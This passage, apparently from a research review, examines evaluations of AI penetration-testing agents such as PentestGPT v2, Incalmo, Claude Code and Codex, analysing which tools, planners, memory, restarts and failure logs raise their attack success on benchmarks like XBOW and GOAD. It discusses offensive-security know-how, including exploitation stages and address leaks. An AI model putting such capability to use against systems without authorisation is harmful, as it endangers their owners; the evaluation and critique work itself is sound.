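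The 67-point gap that The Next Web says the harness closed is the difference between two unaided scores. Half of each score measures finding flaws in compiled software, and the other half measures progress through an attack. On the attack half, Sonnet 5 scored 27 points and Mythos 86, so if the harness closed the gap only there, it was worth about 59 points. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it launched a product to defend against autonomous attacks alongside the report.

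In an update dated 28 October 2026, Booz Allen (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 gained full control of the test network in every attempt, again without added scaffolding. The lack of a harness therefore no longer limits Opus 5's success rate on this network, though a harness might make the attack faster or cheaper.

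## Adding tools, memory and planning to see which failures remain

Booz Allen's harness added tools, memory and feedback together, so we can't tell from the gain which of these the model had lacked. Two groups studied the parts separately by classifying the ways penetration-testing agents fail, building a fix for each, and checking which failures remained.

### Five functions for three agents

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, worked with three agents that divide an attack among several modules: PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal. All three ran on GPT-4, already an old model when the study appeared in September 2025, and a human tester could step in when an agent got stuck. Huang and colleagues measured the share of subtasks completed in seven areas, from reconnaissance to attacks on company user directories. They then added five functions:

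- Global context memory keeps the results of earlier subtasks, so that the agent can use them in later phases and does not repeat its scans.
- Inter-agent messaging passes one module's findings to the next in a structured form. Without it, reconnaissance results sometimes had no influence on later exploits.
- Context-conditioned invocation checks whether an action still makes sense before the agent runs a tool.
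- Adaptive planning reorders or replaces steps when part of the plan fails.
- Real-time monitoring watches the network for changes, so that the agent can react to them quickly.

| Subtasks completed, % | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 25.9 | 41.2 | 52.1 |
| Memory | 38.2 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| Messaging | 41.5 | 57.4 | 63.9 |
| Conditioned tool use | 40.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |
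| Adaptive planning | 53.0 | 52.2 | 72.4 |
| Real-time monitoring | 30.9 | 46.2 | 57.1 |

AutoAttacker and PenHeal gained most from adaptive planning (27 and 20 percentage points), while PentestGPT gained most from messaging (16 points). With their best single additions, AutoAttacker still missed 47% of its subtasks, PentestGPT 43% and PenHeal 28%.

For each of the three agents, the baseline and the five separate gains add up to exactly 100%, which Huang and colleagues list as the agent's maximum. Separate measurements would be unlikely to add up this way for all three, especially since the gains from memory and messaging should overlap (both keep an agent from repeating work). The 100% is probably a sum rather than the result of a run with all five functions, so it isn't evidence that the functions together eliminate every failure.

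The baselines are also doubtful. Huang and colleagues tested three chatbots alongside the agents, and each chatbot's overall score is the plain average of its scores in the seven areas. GPT-4's is 72.7%. The same calculation gives 46% for AutoAttacker, 69% for PentestGPT and 73% for PenHeal, far above the baselines in the table. If those are the right baselines, the only addition that helped was adaptive planning in AutoAttacker. Huang and colleagues may have used harder subtasks to test the additions, but then the agents' scores are not comparable with GPT-4's.

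If the results are comparable, GPT-4 as a plain chatbot did about as well as the best of the 15 repaired agents, all of which were built on GPT-4. But testers intervened to help GPT-4 23 times, compared with five times for PenHeal.

### Intercepting traffic

None of the systems, including the chatbots, completed any of the subtasks that involved intercepting traffic between two machines. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to slow reactions and say that real-time monitoring resolved it, adding five points to each agent's overall score. If the seven areas count equally and monitoring improved nothing else, the agents would now complete 35% of the interception subtasks, which is real progress but still leaves most of them failing. Both assumptions are needed because the published gains are overall scores.

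The failed attempts also seem to have had several causes. Some agents tried to redirect traffic on networks configured to prevent it. Others tried to read encrypted connections without a certificate that the other machine would trust. In a third group of runs, the intercepted traffic contained unencrypted login details that the agent did not recognize. Quicker reactions would not have helped much with any of these problems. The agents needed to read the traffic more carefully and to check whether a method could work on the target before trying it.

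### Type A and Type B failures

Deng and colleagues, in their 2026 study, classified failures by what should cure them. This is how the 200 failed runs they read divide up:

| Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Type A (capability gaps)** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Type B (complexity barriers)** | **58%** |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
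| Committed too early to one route | 16% |
| Kept exploring without moving on to an attack | 12% |
| Completed single stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

In a Type A failure, the agent has the right idea but lacks the means to carry it out. In a Type B failure, it has already shown that it can use its tools, but it searches badly or loses track of what it knows. Deng and colleagues assigned these labels from the logs before trying any repair. If the labels are right, better tools and knowledge should fix Type A failures but not Type B failures.

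The mix of failure types depended on the length of the attack. On XBOW, a benchmark of 104 web challenges that mostly take one to three steps, 68% of failures were Type A. On GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were Type B.

Giving PentestGPT tool documentation tested this prediction and raised its success on XBOW from 27% to 38%, a smaller gain than the prediction implies. PentestGPT had failed on 73% of the challenges. If 68% of those failures were Type A, fixing them all would have added about 50 points, but the documentation added 11. Part of the shortfall arises because the 68% describes five systems together and documentation does not provide every missing tool. An error cascade probably also contributed, because an agent that gets its tool to work may then forget what it found, so that the same run contains failures of both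 types.

Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT v2, which has a repair for each type. Its tool layer gives the model 38 security tools with fixed input and output formats, plus ready-made combinations of tools and a searchable library of documentation. Its planner keeps a tree of possible attack routes and estimates how difficult each one is. Its memory stores hosts, passwords and other findings outside the context window, much as Incalmo's database does. The researchers added these parts one after another to an agent with a plain shell, running on GPT-5.2 in a mode that lets it reason at length before it acts:

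| Parts added so far | XBOW | Practice machines | GOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 hosts |
| Tools | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 hosts |
| Tools and planner | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 hosts |
| Tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 hosts |

The GOAD column is the best support for the division. Tools alone achieved nothing there, and the planner and memory each added a host. The XBOW column fits less well. Tools cured 14 of the 46 percentage points of failure, and planning and memory cured another 17, on the benchmark where Type A failures are supposed to dominate. (GPT-5.2 probably makes fewer tool errors than GPT-4o, so the mix of failures may have changed with the model.)

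The order of the additions matters, as it did with the nested hints. Nobody tested the planner without the tools, so the zero on GOAD measures only the effect of tools on an agent that still plans badly. Tools might be more useful to an agent with a planner.

Another result from Deng and colleagues suggests that the right tools can help on GOAD. Cochise, one of the five older systems, comes with attack tools made for Windows networks. With GPT-4o, it took over one host, while the other four systems took over none. With GPT-5, it took over two, while the others took over one each. The margin is a single host, and Cochise differs from the others in more than its tools. Still, a failure that persists when researchers add general tools may disappear when they add specialized ones, which would mean it was a Type A failure.

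### Do Type B failures share a cause?

Deng and colleagues trace all Type B failures to the agents' inability to judge how difficult a route is while they are on it. An agent that can't tell whether success is three steps away or 30 will stay too long on a hopeless route. If it can't judge when it has enough evidence, it may keep exploring and never attack. And if it doesn't notice its context filling up, it forgets things without warning.

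PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty index for each route:

difficulty = 0.3 × remaining steps + 0.3 × (1 − strength of evidence) + 0.2 × share of context used + 0.2 × (1 − past success rate)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The agent gathers more information if the index is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. In between, the model chooses between the two. The planner drops a route that stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

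The most impressive evidence for the theory is in the study's introduction, where Deng and colleagues write that difficulty assessment cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27% and left Type A unchanged. It is hard to give these figures much weight because the study describes no experiment behind them. Even if they are accurate, nearly half of the Type B failures remained after the fix for their supposed cause.

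The rise from 68% to 77% on XBOW does not isolate the effect of difficulty assessment either, because tree search was added at the same time. Tree search gives an agent other routes to return to, which could help even if its difficulty estimates were useless. It could also have contributed to the change in behaviour on the 13 practice machines, where PentestGPT v2 spent an average of 5.1 steps on a route before switching, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT.

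A tuning experiment comes closer. The planner normally subtracts a penalty for difficulty when it chooses the next route, and Deng and colleagues tried different sizes of penalty with GPT-4o on data from 30 runs they had set aside. Agents completed 68.4% of subtasks without the penalty and 73.8% with the best setting. The 5.4-point gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the best setting using these same data. On the other hand, the difficulty index still controlled when to attack and which routes to drop, so switching off the penalty removed only part of its influence. Difficulty estimates therefore seem to help, but the experiment doesn't show that their absence causes all Type B failures.

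Forgetting, the most common of these failures, seems to be a separate problem from being unable to judge difficulty. Deng and colleagues gave three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) simple instructions after varying amounts of irrelevant tool output. Accuracy was 94% when the context window was 40% full, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. These tasks required no judgement of difficulty, so lacking that judgement may explain why an agent lets its context fill up, but not why a full context makes it forget.

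The theory is also partly true by definition, because the index counts a full context as difficulty. Suppose a route scores 0.5 for remaining steps, 0.5 for evidence, 0.2 for context used and 0.2 for past success. Its index is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.50. If the context then fills to 0.9, the index rises to 0.64, although nothing about the target has changed. Unless the memory clears some space first, the agent then gathers more information, which fills the context further. Calling all four quantities "difficulty" makes it hard to tell which of four possible problems the agent has.

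Deng and colleagues could test for a common cause by removing one quantity at a time. If removing the past success rate brought back early commitment, and removing the context measure brought back forgetting, these would be separate problems that need separate fixes. Changing the weights barely affected their results, but every quantity kept a weight of at least 0.1, so none was removed.

How a remaining failure is labeled depends on the available repairs. PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 practice machines, PlayerTwo, because it had to attack a game protocol that had no public documentation. It found the service, failed three times and abandoned that route. Deng and colleagues count this as a Type B failure, which better tools and larger libraries cannot fix. But if someone documented the protocol and the agent then succeeded, the same failure would count as missing knowledge, which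 is Type A.

On GOAD, the agent worked out how to take the fifth host but ran out of tokens. This fits the description of Type A, in which the agent has a correct idea but fails to carry it out, but the obvious fix is a larger token budget, which belongs to neither type. Type B consists of whatever failures remain after better tooling, and there is no particular reason to expect them to share one cause.

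### Specialized architectures and general-purpose agents

All the repairs above make an agent more specialized. Deng and colleagues argue that many earlier designs of this sort lose their value as models improve. Their five older systems solved between 27% and 39% of XBOW with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues say the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by about half relative to the scores, but in percentage points it narrowed only from 12 to nine.

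Comparing specialized systems only with each other also can't show whether any of them beats an ordinary coding agent. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared three specialized systems built on GPT-5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 30 XBOW challenges, whose official solutions are unpublished. The first system was a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject the agent's actions, and the third also had a planner that explored the target first. Each of these systems ran three times per challenge, while Claude Code ran once, with Claude Opus 4.5.

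| System | Solved at least once | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 |
| With planner and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 |

The extra modules did not help the GPT-5 system solve more challenges, but they made it more reliable. On the 19 challenges that each version could solve, the success rate per run rose from 79% to 93%. The full system was also cheaper, largely because it stopped sooner on challenges it failed. Successful runs took about 11 steps in all three versions.

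Claude Code did slightly better than this table suggests, since it solved 19 challenges with one attempt at each, while the others had three. Opus 4.5 may explain that result, because the comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. The model certainly matters, since the single agent solved only nine challenges with GPT-4.1.

All four systems failed in the same categories, which Bouchari and colleagues take as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. In their three cross-site scripting challenges, however, the systems failed because they lacked a tool. These challenges require the attacker to plant code that runs in a visitor's browser. The planner recognized the flaw every time, but none of the systems had a browser in which to run the code. Adding a planner and an evaluator could not fix that, so the failure remained after every repair in the study.

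Another challenge required several actions at almost the same moment, and the systems failed it for different reasons. The GPT-5 systems could only act one step at a time, while Claude Code could have started parallel agents but did not identify the need for them.

In its best result, PentestGPT v2 with Opus 4.5 solved all but nine of XBOW's 104 challenges. Even if all nine were among these 30, it would have solved the other 21, so 19 is not the most an agent can solve.

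Bouchari and colleagues also conclude that recognizing the vulnerability is the main bottleneck, because the planner missed it in seven challenges and the system failed to exploit it in another four. If the system kept exploiting the vulnerabilities it recognized at the present rate (19 of 23), perfect recognition would raise the total to about 25 solved challenges, while perfect exploitation would raise it to 23. Perfect recognition would therefore solve about two more challenges, but adding a browser might well be the easier fix.

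Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran three plain coding agents on all 104 XBOW challenges. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, solved 70 challenges (67%) in each of two passes and 81 in at least one. The five older systems in Deng and colleagues' study reached 40–49% with the same model, even in the best of three attempts. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt did not improve its score. Dhakal and colleagues had repaired parts of the benchmark, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

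Codex's result also makes the ablation of PentestGPT v2 look less impressive. PentestGPT v2 without any additions solved 54% of XBOW with GPT-5.2, while Codex solved 67% with an older model. This stripped-down version also discarded old text as its context filled up, so the memory may partly have fixed a problem with that design. Any well-built general scaffold would presumably have provided some of the 31 points that the three parts added. Dhakal and colleagues still conclude that specialized software can improve the score, though several runs of a plain agent can match some of the published systems.

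The largest comparison, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested 13 open-source attack frameworks and two coding agents on challenges from XBOW, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the main comparison. The coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialized frameworks. Memory management made a considerable difference, as it did in PentestGPT v2, but one framework performed about as well with a much smaller set of tools as with its full set.

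Knowledge bases often made agents worse. When Peng and colleagues removed them from six frameworks, three improved markedly. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, mainly because it no longer retrieved material that did not match the target and led it to pursue the wrong vulnerability. LuaN1aoAgent scored 83 with its knowledge base and 90 without it. Both scores were well above those of the two coding agents, so specialized design can still help even when one component makes the agent worse.

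## Restarts, longer time limits and notes from failed attempts

An agent's own history can clutter its context, just as a knowledge base can. If that history is hurting the agent's performance, starting again may help more than any new tool. A context reset can test this, but it often also gives the agent an extra try and more budget, and any gain could come from those rather than from the empty context.

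### How a run's history can hold it back

Agents can lose track of important findings. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an agent that ran a whole assessment in one session and then wrote a report that contradicted itself, because the early evidence had dropped out of its context. In a typical case, a 200,000-token window starts with 12,000 tokens of fixed instructions and each phase adds 28,000, so the window is full after (200,000 − 12,000) ÷ 28,000 = 6.7 phases. The agent has no way to notice what then goes missing. Agents can also overlook findings that are still in the window. In the test of crowded contexts by Deng and colleagues, 42% of the failures beyond a 40% load came from ignoring relevant earlier information, and in another 31% the model made up tool output.

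Agents also repeat themselves. *APT-Agent* (2026) compared four kinds of memory in the same attack agent, with five runs each:

| Memory | Repeated actions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Tool results only | 49% | 2 of 5 |
| Running summary | 69% | 1 of 5 |
| Structured log of commands and outcomes | 17% | 5 of 5 |

The difference between five successes and two could be chance, but the repetition rates show that keeping the full conversation did not stop the agent from repeating itself. Summaries made the repetition worse, apparently because they left out details. Notes from failed attempts are also a kind of summary, so restarts that rely on them may have the same problem.

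The third problem is an early wrong belief. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes an agent whose first approach failed. Even when it had identified another vulnerability, it did not try to exploit it and instead wrote about topics such as the significance of CTF competitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models that submitted a wrong flag rarely recovered in the same run. This is weaker evidence of a persistent wrong belief, because challenges that produce a wrong first answer are probably harder to begin with.

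An empty restart removes all three problems, at least for a while. It also throws away whatever the agent had learned, so the agent can make the same mistakes again.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A researcher who restarts the agent twice after failures would see the success rate almost triple, even if clearing the context had no effect.

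This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which is far from true. *CyberEvolver* ran a simple agent 16 times per task on CTF challenges, penetration tests and web flaws, using four open-weight models released between July 2025 and February 2026. These are the averages over all models and benchmarks:

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
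|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 4 | 28% | 62% |
| 16 | 29% | 98% |

The agent solved most of its tasks within a few attempts and almost never solved the others. When it had failed a task four times, twelve more attempts solved it only about 2% of the time. So another independent attempt can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

### Where agents fail in binary exploitation

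*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, 2026), a study by the company Ricerca Security, tested both longer time limits and notes from failed attempts. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 on 28 CTF challenges in binary exploitation, which means attacking a compiled program, usually by making it misuse its memory. The challenges came from competitions held after both models' training cutoffs, and each agent had up to three 60-minute attempts.

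Two experienced evaluators read the logs of the failed runs and recorded how far each one had got. The table counts the challenges in which at least one attempt reached each stage:

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the vulnerability | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Demonstrated it | 26 | 26 |
| Obtained the memory addresses | 15 | 18 |
| Gained usable control over memory | 12 | 19 |
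| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that attackers do not know where anything is. The agents usually had to make the program reveal these addresses before they could finish the attack, and this is where most of their failures occurred. (Codex CLI gained control over memory in 19 challenges but obtained addresses in only 18, so the stages don't form a strict sequence.)

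Once they had the addresses, the agents usually succeeded. Claude Code captured 11 of 15 flags and Codex CLI captured 16 of 18. At these rates, supplying the addresses wherever an agent had demonstrated the flaw would raise the totals to about 19 and 23. If the agents instead always succeeded once they had obtained the addresses themselves, the totals would rise only to 15 and 18. Getting the addresses therefore looks like the bottleneck, although the challenges where the agents failed to get them may also be harder in the later stages. Turning off the randomization in the test environment would check this directly.

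Fujiwara and colleagues describe two common patterns of failure. In one challenge, Codex CLI took control of the program without first getting a valid address to send it to, so it had to redesign the attack and ran out of time. In another, triggering the flaw silently damaged the program's memory, and Claude Code kept retrying the same approach without working out why it failed. More time might have helped Codex CLI. A reset would clear Claude Code's mistaken explanation, but triggering the flaw again would cause the same damage.

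### Doubling the time limit

Fujiwara and colleagues then gave the agents 120 minutes on the challenges they had not solved. Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23. The totals could not have fallen, because the agents did not retry challenges they had already solved.

Some of these gains would probably have occurred without the extra time. If the agents again had three attempts, which the study does not specify, and all 28 challenges were equally hard, luck alone could explain the whole result. Even with no benefit from the extra time, the agents would on average solve the same share of the unsolved challenges as they had of all 28. For Claude Code, that is 39% of 17 challenges, or 6.7, compared with the five it gained. For Codex CLI, it is 57% of 12, or 6.9, compared with seven.

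The challenges were not equally hard, though. Claude Code solved seven of the ten ordinary challenges but none of the seven that involved the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. Applying the same calculation within each of the study's five categories gives about four extra solves for each agent. Even that estimate is probably too high, because difficulty also varies within a category. The extra time therefore probably helped Codex CLI, but the evidence for Claude Code is weak.

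The researchers could use their existing logs to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of another try, by counting only the flags captured after the first 60 minutes of each 120-minute run. An agent that captured a flag earlier did not need the longer limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* uses this kind of comparison. It tracks how many attempts have succeeded as token use grows, so a larger budget does not bring a new random draw. With models released up to November 2025, about 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On its cyber ranges, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. But AISI expects that beyond some point extra steps mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or followed a useless path, and a restart might rescue those runs.

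### Giving agents their own failed logs

In a further experiment, Fujiwara and colleagues picked eight of the hardest challenges and gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt across both agents rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five new challenges. This is one of the largest gains from any kind of notes in security tests, but 2% is a poor baseline.

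The researchers chose these challenges because the agents had failed them, and a group chosen for bad results tends to do better next time. If all 28 challenges were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would be 15% for Claude Code and 25% for Codex CLI. Both agents would fail all their attempts on about seven challenges by chance alone. Fresh attempts at those challenges, without any logs, would succeed about 20% of the time. On this assumption, the logs added only about six percentage points.

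At the other extreme, the challenges may be so hard that the agents' true success rate without logs is about 2%. In that case, the logs added 24 percentage points. The repeated runs in CyberEvolver support this view, since the agent rarely solved a task after failing it four times, though those runs used weaker models on mostly different tasks. Some of Ricerca's hardest challenges also remained unsolved under the longer time limit, which supports the same view. The logs probably helped considerably, but measuring how much would require a comparison with fresh starts without logs, which the study does not report.

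It is also unclear how the logs helped. Fujiwara and colleagues say the logs let the agents correct their strategy. But a log also contains an analysis of the program, which saves the agent from repeating that work and so acts like extra time. Just learning that the last plan failed might also make an agent try something else.

This could explain why an agent's history can hurt during a run and help after it. During the run, the agent may treat its failed plan as unfinished work, but in the next run the same text records a plan that did not work. Telling a fresh agent only which plan an earlier attempt used and that the attempt failed would show how much of the benefit comes from that information.

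### Notes and diagnoses in CyberEvolver

*CyberEvolver* comes closer to the missing comparison because it reports both restarts from scratch and restarts that draw on earlier failures. After each failed run, its system condenses the log and prompts a model to list confirmed facts, rank the agent's mistakes, suggest what the agent should have done instead and score its progress. The system then rewrites parts of the scaffold, such as the prompts and a library of attack guides, and develops the most promising versions further. Each target gets at most 16 runs.

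The study also tested ACE, a simpler method in which the agent keeps a written playbook of lessons. In the version shown here, each target had its own playbook. The figures combine the results of all four models:

| Success within 16 runs | Empty restarts | Restarts with a playbook | Restarts with a revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | 26% | 33% | 38% |
| Penetration tests | 45% | 48% | 66% |
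| Web flaws, no description | 17% | 22% | 29% |
| Web flaws, description supplied | 31% | 30% | 36% |

The playbook helped on three of the four benchmarks. It made no difference on web flaws that the prompt already described, which suggests that the notes mainly helped the agent remember discoveries. The restarts with a playbook also used about 36% fewer input tokens than the empty ones, so they did not succeed by using more. Part of this reduction came from runs stopping once the agent had solved a task. The playbook agent also ran in a different scaffold, which may account for some of the difference.

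To test whether the quality of the diagnosis matters, an ablation removed structured diagnosis, and success fell from 37.5% to 32.5%. The study does not name the benchmark, but 37.5% matches the result for Kimi-K2.5 on the 40 web flaws without descriptions. If the ablation used those 40 flaws, the drop is from 15 tasks to 13, which could easily be chance.

The version without the diagnosis still received a plain summary of each failed run. It solved 13 tasks, while Kimi-K2.5 with empty restarts solved eight, so most of the improvement does not seem to require a structured diagnosis. The ablation also removed the progress score, which the full system uses to choose which versions to develop further. The two lost tasks may therefore result from worse choices between versions and have little to do with the notes.

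### One long run or several short ones

None of these results shows whether a struggling agent should continue or start again. In the closest test in security, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to spend eight hours of computing on one graphics processor. Their agent used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and attempted 36 fairly easy CTF challenges. They tried repeated fresh starts, longer runs, and restarts in which the model revised the task prompt after reading the log of its last failed attempt.

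Restarts with a revised prompt did best. Wei and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 40% over the 58% baseline, which means a success rate above 81%. But much of the gain comes from having more tries, because the baseline counts single attempts and the improved figure counts any success in a series. Revised prompts also did better than empty restarts, which is a fairer comparison.

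The test of longer runs was more limited. Wei and colleagues extended them only from 20 rounds to 30, in a scaffold that did not remove old text from the context, and the agent often got stuck repeating a command. Their result is good evidence that notes can make restarts more efficient for one small 2025 model, but much weaker evidence against letting a current model continue instead of restarting.

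*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a command line, as it does in most security tasks. But the comparison excluded the paper's cyber tasks. The long runs also replaced old text with a summary once the context reached 130,000 tokens, which is similar to restarting with notes.

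Some agents have resets built in. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), D-CIPHER has a planner that hands subtasks to other agents, each of which starts with a fresh context and keeps only its five most recent messages. In the CyberEvolver study, D-CIPHER's solve rate on the CTF challenges was three to eight percentage points higher than that of a single agent with the same model. D-CIPHER also has a planner and used more tokens, so this result does not isolate the effect of the fresh contexts.

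There seems to be no published security experiment that compares continued and reset contexts directly at equal token budgets.

### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would let agents run until they had used up a fixed budget without succeeding, then save the state of each failed run. Researchers would continue every saved run in four ways, with the same additional budget:

| Condition | What the agent has in its context |
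|---|---|
| Continue | Everything from the failed run |
| Restart empty | Only the original task |
| Restart with notes | The task and notes from the failed run |
| Restart with irrelevant notes | The task and equally long notes from a different target |

All four conditions start from the same failures, so the selection of hard tasks affects them equally. Each also gets one new random continuation. If empty restarts beat continuing, the old context did more harm than good. If notes beat an empty restart, comparing them with irrelevant notes shows whether their content helped. An agent might benefit just from reading that an earlier attempt failed, even one on another target.

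Researchers need to treat the target the same way in every condition. Wei and colleagues point out that some systems lock accounts or block addresses after failed attempts, so clearing the agent's context does not reset the target. If researchers restart the target only when they restart the agent, they could mistake the benefit of an unlocked account for the benefit of an empty context.

The experiment must also prevent agents from giving up early. *CTFusion* (2026) found that 24% of 2,866 failed CTF attempts ended because the agent gave up, and an agent that quits right after the saved point would leave its extra budget unused. Wei and colleagues removed the option to give up.

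Agents with equal token budgets can still take different numbers of steps, because the model processes its whole context again at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context and the additional budget is 5 million tokens. An agent that continues with 120,000 tokens of history can take about 32 more steps, while one that restarts with 10,000 can take about 65. The extra steps are an advantage of restarting that is unrelated to buried findings or wrong beliefs, so researchers should also compare success after the same number of steps.

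The experiment would be large but affordable. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 runs in each of the four conditions, or 1,160 in total, and more if many runs share tasks. AISI reported an average cost of around $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, the four conditions would cost about $12,000, plus the cost of the failed runs they start from.

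## What a jump in success can and cannot show

In each experiment so far, the agent did better with some kind of help, which suggests that the lack of that help was holding it back. This inference is often at least partly right, but nearly every result also has another explanation that fits the numbers about as well.

| Case | Supplied | Left to the agent | Success without → with help | Researchers' conclusion | Strongest rival explanation |
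|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: GPT-4, 2024 | Public description of the flaw | Building and running an exploit | 7% → 87%, any of five attempts | Finding flaws is harder than exploiting them | The description led to a published exploit |
| OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Rough plan of the attack | Every step of it | No solves → no solves | The models could not find a way into the web server | A later obstacle hid the value of the plan |
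| Liu and colleagues: GPT-5.5, June 2026 | Addresses of web flaws | Finding the right input and proving the effect | 16% → 32% per attempt | Finding endpoints is a dominant bottleneck | The hint also reveals which flaws earn credit |
| Yu and colleagues: HexStrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro, June 2026 | Identifier of the flaw and sample attacks | Adapting and running the attack | Unaided rate not reported → 90% | Reconnaissance is the weak phase | The sample attacks did much of the work (66% without them) |
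| Yang and colleagues: GPT-4o, 2025 | Experts' answers for three early stages | Writing and repairing the exploit | 31% → 67% | Decision-making is a major bottleneck | More of the gain came from listing weaknesses |
| Singer and colleagues: Sonnet 4, 2025 | Incalmo's tasks, software and services | Choosing tasks and hosts | 3 → 37 of 40 networks | Abstraction matters more than model size | The tools suit these networks unusually well |
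| Anthropic: Sonnet 3.5, January 2026 | Incalmo | Choosing tasks and hosts | Gave up → 48 databases | The model had the strategy but lacked the skills | Incalmo's short menu fixes most of the strategy |
| Deng and colleagues: GPT-5.2, 2026 | Tools, planner and memory | Choosing and carrying out attacks | 54% → 85% on XBOW | Agents plan badly because they misjudge difficulty | The stripped-down agent was a weak baseline |
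| Fujiwara and colleagues: Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, 2026 | Logs of the agents' failed attempts | The whole attack | 2% → 26% per attempt | The logs let agents correct their strategy | The tasks were chosen because the agents had failed them |

### Enough for success, but perhaps more than enough

A large jump shows that the things supplied were together enough for success on those tasks, with that model and scaffold. This conclusion is solid for Incalmo. Singer and colleagues ran five trials per network, and Incalmo with Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five in 28 of the 40 networks, while the agent with a shell did so in none.

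Whether Incalmo was enough depends on the goal, though, since it could steal something valuable in almost every network but usually couldn't take everything. Over its five trials, it obtained every critical asset in only nine networks and at least half in 21. The shell agent never got more than 24% of the assets in any network.

The jump also does not show which parts of Incalmo were needed. For example, the ablations never removed its command-and-control service, so that service could be essential or almost irrelevant. The service avoids a problem that Sonnet 4 had when it worked from a shell. After breaking into a server, the model often sent each later command through the original exploit, which is fragile, especially when the attack has to pass through several hosts.

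### When help changes nothing

Suppose an agent can neither find a flaw nor write an exploit for it, and the attack needs both:

| | No exploit supplied | Exploit supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw not revealed** | 0% | 0% |
| **Flaw revealed** | 0% | 100% |

If an agent needs two kinds of help together, adding either one alone won't raise its success. A researcher who tests them one at a time will get two null results and might conclude that neither matters. Looking for a single bottleneck won't help either, for the same reason.

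OpenAI's rough plan, which led to progress but no solves, was probably a milder case of this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* mentions a more extreme case from PACEbench, a benchmark built from known flaws. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. Describing the flaw behind the firewall might well have changed nothing, even if the agent badly needed that information.

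An effect can also be small because the agent barely needs help. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% without descriptions on a set of 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, so descriptions could have added at most ten percentage points. The original CVE-Bench results of March 2025 were different. For those, *CyberEvolver* lists a small gain from descriptions on one measure and a drop from 8.0% to 7.0% on another. The agents failed on most flaws with or without descriptions, so they evidently lacked something else as well.

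Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting the baseline, counting intermediate steps, and supplying both kinds of help at once.

### The order in which help arrives

A crossed design tests every combination of the things supplied. Yu and colleagues came close to one, because they ran five agents on Gemini 3 Pro with and without a knowledge base of sample attacks, and supplied the flaw's identifier whenever an agent failed to find it. Their counts allow an estimate of the missing top row:

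| Success over 250 cases | Without knowledge base | With knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifier never supplied** | about 36% | 62–75% |
| **Identifier supplied when needed** | 57% | 75% |

The 36% is the end-to-end baseline estimated earlier. The range in the top right comes from the 33 cases in which an agent had the knowledge base but failed to identify the flaw. Anywhere from none to all 33 may be among the 188 successful exploits, which leaves 155 to 188 successes without the identifier.

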